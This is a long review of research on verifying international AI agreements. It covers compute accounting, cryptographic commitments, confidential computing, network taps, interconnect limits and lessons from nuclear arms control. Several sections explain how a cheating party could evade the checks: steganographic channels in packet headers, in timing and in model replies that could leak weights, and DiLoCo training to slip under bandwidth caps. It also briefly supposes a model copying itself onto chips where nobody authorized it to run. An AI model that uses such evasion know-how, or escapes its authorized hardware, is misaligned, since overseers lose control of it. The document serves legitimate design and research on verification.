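# Research priorities for AI verification: the state of the field and the work most worth doing next

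## What AI verification has to prove, and why that is hard

AI verification is the set of methods one party, usually a state, uses to check that another follows agreed rules on building and running artificial intelligence. A state that limits its own AI work while a rival secretly continues weakens itself, so neither side has much reason to accept limits unless it can find out whether the other is cheating. Arms control has faced the same problem. Governments did not accept the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had spent decades working out how to verify it. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would threaten them much. Harack, Trager and colleagues draw both comparisons in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report led from Oxford. They suspect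 that states will need robust checks before binding themselves on AI, because of its potentially high strategic value.

AI verification, which concerns what a possibly dishonest party did with its machines, is easily confused with two related subjects. Formal software verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Ordinary model testing measures how a given model behaves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a perfect set of tests would not help a tester who could not run it confidentially, or who did not know that other models existed.

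### One agreement, two parties

Suppose two states, A and B, agree that certain data centers on each side will run only models from an approved list and will train no new ones. For A's data centers, A is the Prover because it has to show that it is following the rule, and B is the Verifier because it checks. The roles reverse for B's data centers. Both terms come from computer security, and Baker and colleagues trace them to a 1985 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and others.

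Harack and colleagues design verification for a Prover that wants to demonstrate its compliance but will also cheat wherever it expects to get away with it. This is probably the right assumption to make about a rival government, even though the two motives seem contradictory.

B can check a claim, meaning a statement precise enough for evidence to support or contradict, such as "From 1 to 30 June, the 10,000 chips in this building ran only inference, and only on models from the list." It cannot check a promise that A will use its data centers responsibly, because intentions leave no evidence. Inference means running a finished model, and training means making or changing one. To write the claim, negotiators have to decide whether fine-tuning an approved model, which means adjusting it slightly on fresh data, counts as training a new one. Engineers cannot build a check for it until that is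 settled.

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so B can walk through the building, confirm the make and number of every chip, and still not know whether A kept its word. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses almost exactly this case to explain the problem. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects advanced AI built under present conditions to be catastrophic. The *Summary* condenses MIRI's longer study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

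### Why the checking starts from chips

AI models are built from data, algorithms and compute (the chips, or the amount of calculation they do). Data and algorithms are information, so rules about them are hard to verify. If one party deletes a dataset in front of inspectors, the other still can't know whether a copy exists elsewhere. Algorithms take up very little storage, engineers know parts of them from memory, and their owners keep them secret.

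Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, each is in one place at a time, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Electricity could also be tracked, but it has so many other uses that Baker and colleagues think accounting for it would intrude more on ordinary life than accounting for chips.

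Chips are still hard to police. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material, because the same machines serve hospitals, advertisers and armies. The best consumer graphics cards also come close to AI chips in performance, so a treaty that ignores them leaves a gap. As algorithms improve, a violation takes fewer chips.

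B can do some checking without A's help by studying satellite images, intercepting communications and recruiting informants. US–Soviet nuclear arms control relied on these unilateral methods alone until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They work well for missile silos, but a satellite image of a data center shows its rough scale and not whether it is being used for training or inference. An informant inside the building might know more, but B may be unable to use the information because a public accusation could expose the informant.

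So B also needs cooperative methods, in which A declares its facilities, admits inspectors and allows equipment on site. B can then use the unilateral methods to check A's declarations.

The equipment can be part of the AI chip (on-chip) or sit elsewhere (off-chip). An on-chip mechanism could be a circuit that signs a statement about which code ran, and an off-chip one could be a tap on a network cable or a meter on a power line. Harack and colleagues estimate that a new on-chip feature would need several years to spread through a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, and might need help from designers such as NVIDIA and Huawei. They think off-chip devices might take as little as several months of focused effort, but that estimate deserves some caution because they also say the cost and time of deploying network hardware at scale remain open questions.

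### Fixing a record without showing it

Whatever equipment is used, it produces records that A would rather not let B read. A cryptographic commitment lets A fix a record now and reveal it later, and B can then tell whether it has changed.

The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. For a file containing only the word "hello", the string begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter produces a string that begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to construct two different files with the same string.

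In the running case, A writes a log of what its chips did in June, hashes it, and gives B the 64 characters. B learns nothing about the contents. In September B challenges the record, and A produces the log, either to B directly or inside some facility that both sides trust. Whoever does the check hashes the file again and compares. If A has altered a single digit since June, the strings will not match. (There is a catch with short or predictable files: B could hash guesses until one fitted, as anyone can do with "hello". A therefore adds a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveals both together.)

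A does not have to open everything, either. Say A commits separately to each of a million job records, and B picks *k* of them at random to inspect. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, B catches at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, one record in a thousand is false, and B has about a 96% chance of catching the fraud by checking 3,200 records picked at random. The total number of records hardly affects that chance, so with a million records, B would need to open only about a third of one percent.

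The formula assumes that B recognizes a false record on opening it, but the commitment proves only that the log has not changed since June. If A wrote a false log in June and hashed it, the hashes will still match. Some other evidence has to connect the log to what the chips did.

Confidential computing is one way to examine such a record, or a model, without reading it. It is a set of chip features, already on sale in some AI chips, that hide data during a computation and attest to which code ran. Suppose B wants to run a secret test on A's secret model. Both sides first read and agree on the small program that will apply the test. A then encrypts the model, and B the test, so that only that program, running on that particular hardware, can decrypt them. The chip runs the program while hiding the contents from everyone, including the machine's owner. It then signs the result with a secret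 key stored inside it, so both sides know the answer came from the agreed program. This works only if the key stays secret and the contents stay hidden, and Baker and colleagues expect the current versions of these protections to be hackable.

### The transparency-security tradeoff

The simplest way to check A would be to let B see everything: the code, the users' requests, and the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. But anyone who can read the weights can copy them, so proving A's compliance this way would also give its rival A's most valuable secrets. Writers on arms control call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and Harack and colleagues treat it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they study. This tradeoff has wrecked inspections before. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared that what they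 learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack him.

The severity of the tradeoff depends a lot on the method. An inspector who walks the aisles of a data center without instruments sees the layout, the inventory and the cabling, which is roughly what the inspector came to see. A method would not harm A if it revealed only whether the rule holds, or only what B's spies already know. Most methods reveal more than that, but less than full access would.

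Researchers disagree about how readily states would disclose where their chips are. Harack and colleagues worry that armed forces will refuse to reveal all their chip locations, since an adversary could use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues are less worried, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent applies to declaring sites but not to disclosing weights or code, because disclosing those hands over the asset itself.

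B also has to keep its test questions secret, because if A can read them in advance, it can prepare a model that passes and behaves differently afterwards. But if A cannot read the questions, it has to worry that B is using them to extract information from the model. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the agreed program release only a pass or a fail. Each result reveals very little, but thousands of them might reveal more, so A would presumably also want a cap on the number of tests.

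### Proving that nothing else happened

A's claim has a positive half (these chips ran approved models) and a negative half (they did nothing else). A can support the positive half fairly easily by pointing to the work and offering to have it checked. The negative half leaves A with no work to point to, so A would have to rule out every way the forbidden computation could have happened. There are a great many ways, since any suitable chip can do any suitable computation.

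The problem is tractable because the number of chips is finite. A's building holds 10,000 of them, and June has 720 hours, so they can do at most 7.2 million chip-hours of work that month. If B confirms that 6.9 million of those went to approved inference, A can have diverted at most 300,000 chip-hours. Assuming for illustration that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that amounts to about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit used to measure the computation that goes into training).

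Whether that is tolerable depends on the treaty's threshold. If the treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the June gap is too small to hide one. But A can save a partly trained model and continue training it in July, and three months of the same gap add up to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the threshold. B therefore has to total the compute it could not account for over the life of the agreement, or reduce the gap.

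The subtraction also assumes that those 6.9 million chip-hours went where A said. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026) makes this assumption explicit. It considers a Verifier that uses a trusted power meter to check whether the reading leaves room for covert work. The analysis has to assume that the declared computation ran, because a power meter cannot confirm it. Without that assumption, the analysis could not rule out that A declared a full month of inference, did half of it, trained a model in the remaining time, and presented an electricity reading that looked about right.

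### Correct declarations and complete ones

In practice, B starts with A's declaration, which consists of a list of its data centers and logs of what ran in them. A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete, and Baker and colleagues split each of these failures into two types. In the running case, the four types look like this.

| What A does | What B needs to establish |
|---|---|
| Logs a training run as inference | The declared work is the work that ran |
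| Truthfully logs a model that is not on the approved list | The declared work obeys the rule |
| Trains a model in a declared data center and leaves it out of the log | The declared chips did nothing else |
| Trains a model in a data center B has never heard of | No other large collection of chips exists |

The first two rows concern correctness and the last two concern completeness, and these call for quite different research. Repeating a sample of A's logged jobs on trusted hardware can expose a false log, but it cannot reveal a building that is missing from the list. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose help with the third row by making it hard to get the results of unlogged work out of a declared data center, but they do not help find hidden data centers. Finding those depends on supply-chain records, satellite images and intelligence.

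All four have to hold at once. If B would catch the first three kinds of cheating 95% of the time but the fourth only 20% of the time, a sensible cheat would choose the fourth, and B's chance of catching it would be about 20%. (A could also spread small violations over several rows, which would complicate the calculation.) This is a reason to work on the weakest check first, but effort has not gone there. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found more attention to controlling chips already under monitoring than to finding hidden ones, although they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

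## How mature the field is, and what more work could yield

That imbalance may partly reflect how new the subject is. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "work on AI verification is in its infancy", and they expected further work to improve understanding considerably.

Their argument starts from the component fields, which are mature. Cryptographers have used commitments for decades, and network engineers copy traffic off cables every day. Nobody has yet mastered combining them. A device that fingerprints all the traffic between A's chips requires both techniques, but it also has to withstand tampering by A, and A has to believe that B hasn't hidden a spying tool inside. Harack and colleagues wrote that such a system did not yet exist and that its abilities were speculative.

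They then reason that researchers should learn a lot from further work because the challenges overlap. They give this step a single sentence, and "overlap" could mean two things. An advance on one problem might also help with the others, or engineers might have to solve several problems at once before anything works, which would slow progress. Research could also improve understanding without producing a working system. For example, two years of research might show that no building can keep secrets from both of the states that run it, which would be useful to know but bad for most of the designs.

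They think the most important question is whether privacy-preserving checks are realistic at full strength. At that strength, a rule could apply to each byte of data and cover many computations on many machines, perhaps in several countries.

### What states could verify now, and in five years

Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and judge how well states could verify an example or two from each.

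| Family | Example | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Working jointly toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting a computational emergency and responding | No | Maybe |
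| Regulate | Rules for data-center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The sending state sets the political limits on transfers, because it has to find the risk of misuse tolerable. Only the row covering A's claim about its 10,000 chips changes from no to yes. Weapons remain difficult because almost any detail of their design could help an adversary plan countermeasures.

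For data centers, Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could provide politically workable verification at a few key sites in about a year, and that more robust systems covering more compute would take one to three years of intense effort. They think most of the technology already exists and that deploying it cooperatively is the larger job. But both of their designs rely on a neutral data center, which the two sides would build and monitor together so that it can check secret data without showing it to either of them. They write that it is not yet fully clear whether anyone can build one, or how long it would take, so the "Yes" in the table depends on a facility that may not be possible.

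Their analysis rests on four assumptions chosen to make verification harder. Developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so B has to watch small sites as well as large ones. Algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same number of chips achieves much more. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Treaties may have to govern even that work in detail. A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

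These assumptions make the problem harder, but the one-to-three-year estimate is still not cautious, because it assumes that governments want the system and will pay for it. The time that has passed since July 2025 therefore doesn't by itself bring the system closer. In December 2026, the LessWrong writer David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools were still not ready to deploy. He thinks that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them restart the data centers.

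Scher and Thiergart had taken a similar view two years earlier. Most of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research first, but they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. If they are right, states could verify some limits with today's methods, but they would have to leave many machines idle and expose many secrets. Research would reduce both problems.

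### Four claims and the tools they share

We can test the word "overlap" by checking which tools each of four possible treaty claims would need. Three come from the running case: A did no large training run, A's chips ran only inference, and they ran only approved models. The fourth is emergency detection, in which states agree to watch for dangerous computations and respond to them. A hypothetical example is a model that has copied itself onto chips where nobody authorized it to run.

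Recomputation means repeating a sample of A's logged jobs on trusted hardware. A bandwidth limit restricts how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The outside link can carry text, but it is too slow for the constant updates that chips exchange when many of them train one model. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

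| Tool | No large training run | Inference only | Approved model only | Emergency detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Committed record of traffic or code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if B can check it quickly |
| Recomputation of a sample | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only afterwards |
| Neutral data center | Yes | Yes | Yes | For secret evidence |
| Bandwidth limit | Yes | Yes | No | Little |
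| Zero-knowledge proof of which model replied | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Search for undeclared chips | Yes | If the claim covers the whole country | If the claim covers the whole country | Yes |
| Fast alarm and agreed response | Helps to stop a run early | Little | Little | Yes |

The entries on training largely follow Scher and Thiergart. The emergency column relies more on judgment, because Harack and colleagues say only that the same set of hardware mechanisms would greatly advance both emergency preparation and regulation.

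The top half of the table supports the hopeful meaning of "overlap". A better way to record what passes between chips would help with all four claims, and so would a working neutral data center. The lower half supports it less, since a bandwidth limit can't tell an approved model from a forbidden one. The engineering firm Amodo draws the same distinction between general-purpose tools and tools that serve a single claim. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in August 2026, the firm asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most to them, so that it knows what to build. (Amodo is building a pilot system, so it has an interest in the field's growth.)

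Using the same tools to check several claims also carries a risk. If A found a way to feed false data into the traffic record, B would lose its evidence for several claims at once. Harack and colleagues suggest running their two designs in parallel, one based on confidential computing and the other on network hardware, so that B doesn't have to trust a single source. That would help with the record, but both designs send their evidence to the same kind of neutral data center.

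A recent advance shows how much a narrow tool can improve. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues listed zero-knowledge proofs among the topics for further research, and said that major advances could overturn the whole technical picture. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a specific model produced a specific reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that in a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

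That rules out proving every reply, but B could ask for proofs of a sample. Suppose A commits to a million replies of 1,024 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text) and B picks a thousand at random. At the reported speed of 110 tokens per second, one GPU could prove them all in just over two and a half hours. If one reply in a hundred had come from a different model, B would almost certainly find out. B still would not know what else the chips had done. The assurance also has a gap, because the developers don't promise that their paper, their formally checked protocol and the code that runs all match.

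### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Progress on one verification problem might also make another worse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay in the national-security magazine *War on the Rocks* by the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that AI verification problems "interact recursively" in this way. Its test case is an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it starts, and let the other monitor it.

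He describes a loop. A fears what B could learn from A's data, so A provides less. B is then less sure that A is complying. Opponents of the agreement within B point to this doubt and demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and makes A more afraid.

Better technology can speed this up. Software that detects a forbidden training run from power and traffic data can also reveal how often A's laboratories run experiments or how reliable A's computing base is. A also has to consider what B's future systems might extract from data B stores today. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

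This argument applies best to tools that collect open-ended measurements. A power meter with finer readings detects more cheating but also reveals more about the work, and analysts who combine its readings with satellite images and hiring data will learn even more.

It fits much less well where the two sides fix the output beforehand. A better zero-knowledge proof doesn't expose more of A's model, and a bandwidth limit can work without anyone reading the data. Daley accepts part of this, noting that a well-specified zero-knowledge protocol can bound what its transcript reveals under stated assumptions. For network taps, it depends on what the tap sends B. If the tap sends only commitments, A can know fairly precisely what it has disclosed, though the number and timing of the commitments may still show how busy the chips are. If the tap sends traffic statistics, B's analysts have another source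 of information about A.

Shared tools with narrow outputs are therefore the advances most likely to help verify several claims, which gives funders a reason to prefer them. Daley calls for a similar property, "filterability", which would let the inspected party check what a monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed. He cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but regards it as conjecture that the same approach could work for large computing clusters against a hostile state.

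Choosing narrow tools doesn't deal with the domestic half of the loop, because a politician who wants the agreement to fail can demand more certainty whatever the tool reveals. It also doesn't help if one side expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance. Daley points out that the leader would then have little reason to join, because giving its rival warning would weaken its advantage.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defense think tank, goes further and objects to the whole comparison with arms control. It argues that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over the industrial base behind it. This is a serious objection to treaties that would cap AI capability, but it has less force against rules for what particular chips may do. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already have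 long experience of checking materials inside an ordinary industry, because they monitor the uranium and plutonium in civilian nuclear power.

### Six years of literature and a small field

Amodo dates the start of the field to a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which appeared about a month before the language model GPT-3. The report was mainly about how users, regulators and academics could check AI developers' claims. OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development* summarizes the report and lists ten mechanisms, including outside audits, audit trails, secure hardware for machine learning and precise measurement of the compute a project uses. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a Georgetown University policy brief on arms control for military AI, extended the field to treaties between rival states.

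In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs, in which the Prover keeps records of its training and the Verifier repeats parts of it. Today's recomputation schemes descend from this proposal. The surveys that followed include *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper that compared ten methods for detecting unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers, and grouped them by the access they need from the suspected state. Scher and Thiergart's study appeared in November 2024, and long reports by Harack and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues appeared in 2025.

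In 2024, published research showed which tools might work but gave little evidence of how much overhead they would add or how they would fail. By 2026, more of the research consisted of measurements, designs for specific devices, and code that others could run, and a few groups had begun pilots on real AI hardware. For example, a figure for FlashProve's overhead is now available.

The same people appear repeatedly in this literature. Harack and colleagues, 27 people in all, include Brundage from the 2020 report and Scher from MIRI's study. Agreement between the major reports is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached it independently.

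Figures for the field's size are scarce. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes "a small group of engineers" working on the technology. About 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students attended a two-day event in April that used data on past treaties (Uppsala University, 2026). That shows some interest among people in arms control, but most of them presumably don't build verification hardware.

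There is no good public total for funding either. Amodo mentions a government-funded red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) at a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, so there is some public money. Amodo says it would like to see many more teams. If Harack and colleagues are right about the component fields, most of the people for those teams already work in networking, chip security, cryptography and treaty inspection, and the difficulty is getting them to work on this problem together.

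Political demand has grown faster than the field. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend speeding up verification technology, even though they aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They include it among measures whose costs are low or whose benefits are clear even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely.

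### What research and politics each did in nuclear arms control

Harack and colleagues support their call for early research by noting that technical work on nuclear verification went on at significant scale for many years before states relied on it in agreements such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty). Amodo names the American Project Vela and the US–Soviet Joint Verification Experiment as models. This history supports early research, although politics determined when the research mattered.

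In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections for doubtful cases. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. As Daley recounts, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. Inspections also offered opportunities to spy. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests, the category that required intrusive checking.

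The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had already started Project Vela in 1959 to improve the detection of nuclear tests. The program paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs and for satellites that watched for explosions in space. Governments signed the ban on tests in space about two months before the first of those satellites went into orbit in October 1963. Several years of research had not removed enough doubt to settle the argument over underground tests.

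Doubt also helped opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though Daley calls this effect real but uncertain in practice. Opponents could assume that muffling was easy and argue that any remaining risk ruled out a ban, while supporters could stress how hard it was to do in secret. Daley expects the same dispute over AI compute thresholds. He recommends that the two sides agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, and that independent groups repeat the tests.

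The Joint Verification Experiment tested ways to verify a 1974 treaty in which the American and Soviet governments agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size, and the treaty remained unratified. In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their instruments to the test site in Nevada, and in September American scientists took theirs to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Two years later both governments ratified the treaty with new verification rules. Both sides had methods for measuring explosions before 1988, but the experiment let each see the methods work on the other's territory, which laboratory research could not have done.

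The INF Treaty raised a narrower technical problem because it banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. It argues that AI offers no comparable signal, because nothing about a model's weights or code shows from the outside whether it will escalate a conflict. That is a good reason to doubt treaties about how military models behave, but a weaker reason to doubt rules about compute, since chips occupy buildings, draw power and send data through cables. The neutron measurements also depended on politics, because inspectors could take them only after the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection on a scale that earlier leaders had not.

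*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the broadest review of this record from an AI perspective. It compares the verification of nonproliferation treaties, US–Soviet arms limits and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used system had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in the record.

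All of these strong systems replaced weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Access grew over the decades even though each side feared spying, which counts somewhat against Daley's loop. But progress was slow. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty still has not entered into force.

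That makes one to three years look optimistic for a full AI verification system. The engineering might well go faster, because much of the equipment already exists. But governments would also have to trust the results, and the Joint Verification Experiment suggests they would first want to run tests together. Baker adds that states are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than they were for nuclear weapons, at least until the risks seem more pressing.

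The IAEA's early system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. This is the worst failure in Baker's review, and it has a close parallel in AI. Governments greatly strengthened the rules only after Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspections were going on. Baker therefore recommends building a limited verification system for AI early, with legal powers that let inspectors close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. In the running case, the first agreement should give B the right to visit undeclared sites, even if B doesn't yet have a good way to find them.

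## Recording what a data center computes

A's log could have been false when A committed to it, so B needs evidence from the machines themselves about what the 10,000 chips did in June. A wants to be sure that whatever collects this evidence doesn't also pass A's secrets to B.

Most current designs collect the evidence from network cables. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that Naci Cankaya of MIRI released for criticism, uses network taps by default, which copy or fingerprint the traffic passing through a cable. In Cankaya's design, other machines evaluate the evidence, so the taps can be very simple.

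### From the cable to the hash

Cankaya and colleagues have published a detailed design for taps at the edge of a data center. In the running case it would work roughly like this:

1. A and B agree on a boundary around a group of chips, here the whole building. Physical monitoring has to ensure that information can leave only through known cables.
2. Inspectors trace every cable that crosses the boundary, including the ones for maintenance and remote administration. A disconnects any that they can't account for.
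3. B puts a tap on each remaining link. A passive tap on optical fiber is a piece of glass that diverts 5 or 10% of the light. An active tap intercepts the traffic and sends it on.
4. A processor in the tap gathers the traffic into blocks and hashes each block.
5. The hashes, and nothing else, go to B over a separate fiber. A puts its own splitter on that fiber, so it sees every bit that B receives and can recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic.
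6. A stores the traffic. When B later challenges a hash, A delivers the matching data to a neutral data center for checking.

A can monitor the fiber that carries the hashes, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Even if B supplies the hash processor, A can detect any extra data it sends.

A hash matches only an exact copy, so the tap must hash only what A will keep. Operators rarely store packet headers, the addressing information attached to each piece of traffic, so Cankaya and colleagues hash only the contents. The headers could then carry hidden messages. For example, a computer inside the building could use port number 5000 to mean "no" and 5001 to mean "yes". The tap therefore overwrites such fields with random numbers, which A and B generate together so that neither can choose them. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because A could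 otherwise encode a message in the gaps between them.

The guessing problem from the "hello" example also applies here. Chatbots often send replies one token at a time, and a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. If the tap hashed each token separately, B could hash every candidate and read the replies of A's customers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single Bitcoin-mining chip could guess almost any sensible phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing a hundred packets together prevents this.

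### Why the taps go at the boundary

The fast links between AI chips commonly run at 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 gigabytes per second. Suppose a tap computes one 32-byte hash for every megabyte. It produces 50,000 hashes a second, or 1.6 megabytes, and a home internet connection could carry that. But A has to keep the traffic itself to answer challenges, and a full link carries

$$50\ \text{GB/s} \times 86{,}400\ \text{s} \approx 4.3\ \text{petabytes a day.}$$

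If each of A's 10,000 chips had one such link running at full speed, A would have to store 43 exabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues price a 28-terabyte hard drive at €500. At that price, A would spend about €770 million on drives every day.

Much less data crosses the edge of the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and that every token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging. A's chips would then send out 4 gigabytes a second, or about 350 terabytes a day, which fits on 13 drives. A wouldn't need to store all of this, since it could regenerate most of the packaging. The tokens alone, at four bytes each, would take up about 7 terabytes a day.

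Designers therefore tap the boundary and log what goes in and out, which at an inference site means users' prompts and the model's replies. Recomputing a sample of the replies shows how many of the 7.2 million chip-hours the log accounts for. A would have to send the results of any other work out through a tapped cable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists claims that intercepted traffic could support, including that only approved models served users and that no unreported training took place, even within a single rack.

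The main leak is in the replies. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt on different hardware, so whoever repeats the work has to tolerate small mismatches, and A can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. For a site with 200,000 chips, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A's 10,000 chips would need about 46 days. These are worst cases, in which every chip is busy with inference and A controls every reply, but 46 days is short compared with how long a treaty is meant to last. Closing the leak depends on how exactly the computation can be repeated.

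Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), gives a far lower figure of roughly 100 bits a second for a well-constrained boundary tap. The two estimates presumably make different assumptions about the replies. He says his figure needs testing against real traffic, and he regards the size of these hidden channels as the most important unknown in deciding whether boundary taps are enough. At 100 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years to leak, but the channel could still carry a megabyte a day, the equivalent of a long book's text. So even a very good boundary tap would do little against secret work whose output is short, such as a list of flaws in a rival's software.

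### Sampling the traffic inside

Taps inside the building would give B evidence about the computation as well as its results. When many chips train one model, they constantly exchange gradients, which are adjustments to the model's weights calculated from each chip's share of the data. In Cankaya's worked example, the links out of a 256-chip unit can carry 204.8 terabits a second. Nobody could store all of that, but if B tapped only some of the links, A would use the others.

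He suggests putting a glass splitter on every link and connecting them all to an optical switch, which picks a link at random and passes its light to a recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would yield about 20 gigabits a second, which a single processor could handle. A can't predict which moment B will capture. Any captured block of gradients is practically unique, so rerunning part of a declared job will show whether the block came from it. He estimates that the materials would cost $25,000 per unit, about 0.2% of the unit's price. Tapping other internal links could raise the cost to about 1.5% of the price.

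A glass splitter can tap only traffic that travels through suitable fiber. Within a rack, chips increasingly communicate over copper, and one current NVIDIA design joins 72 chips this way. To tap copper, B would need help from the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters, and Cankaya expects at least a year's lead time before manufacturing. Google's pods can hold more than 9,000 chips, and A's whole data center would be only slightly larger than one of them. The links inside a pod are also hard to tap. If B tapped only the links between pods, a pod could complete a frontier training run without any of its traffic crossing a tap.

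Even on fiber, a splitter takes light from links that have little to spare, and Cankaya expects a measurable rise in failures across a large site. Encryption may become a bigger problem over time. NVIDIA is moving toward chips that encrypt the traffic between them with keys the owner cannot extract. It might then be impossible to show what the traffic means, even with a perfect copy of it.

### Making large training runs slow

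B can also restrict traffic without recording it. Scher and Thiergart's group of 128 chips, with fast links between the chips and a slow link to the outside, is a "fixed set", a term from a 2024 RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) shows why this could work by estimating the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy of the model has to share about 1.3 terabytes of gradients after every step. With ten-second steps, each copy sends and receives on the order of 100 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips running inference on the same model needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second for its prompts and replies.

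They then measured the difference on two connected servers, each with two older NVIDIA chips. Training a model with 8 billion parameters sent about a gigabyte a second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes. They propose a cap of one megabyte a second for this setup. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes a second, fairly close to the cap. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded it, so a real rule would need an exception that A might try to exploit.

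An operator can get under the cap by using DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before they share results. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it, traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, 10 terabytes would take almost four months to send, but 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours, a delay that someone determined to cheat could tolerate.

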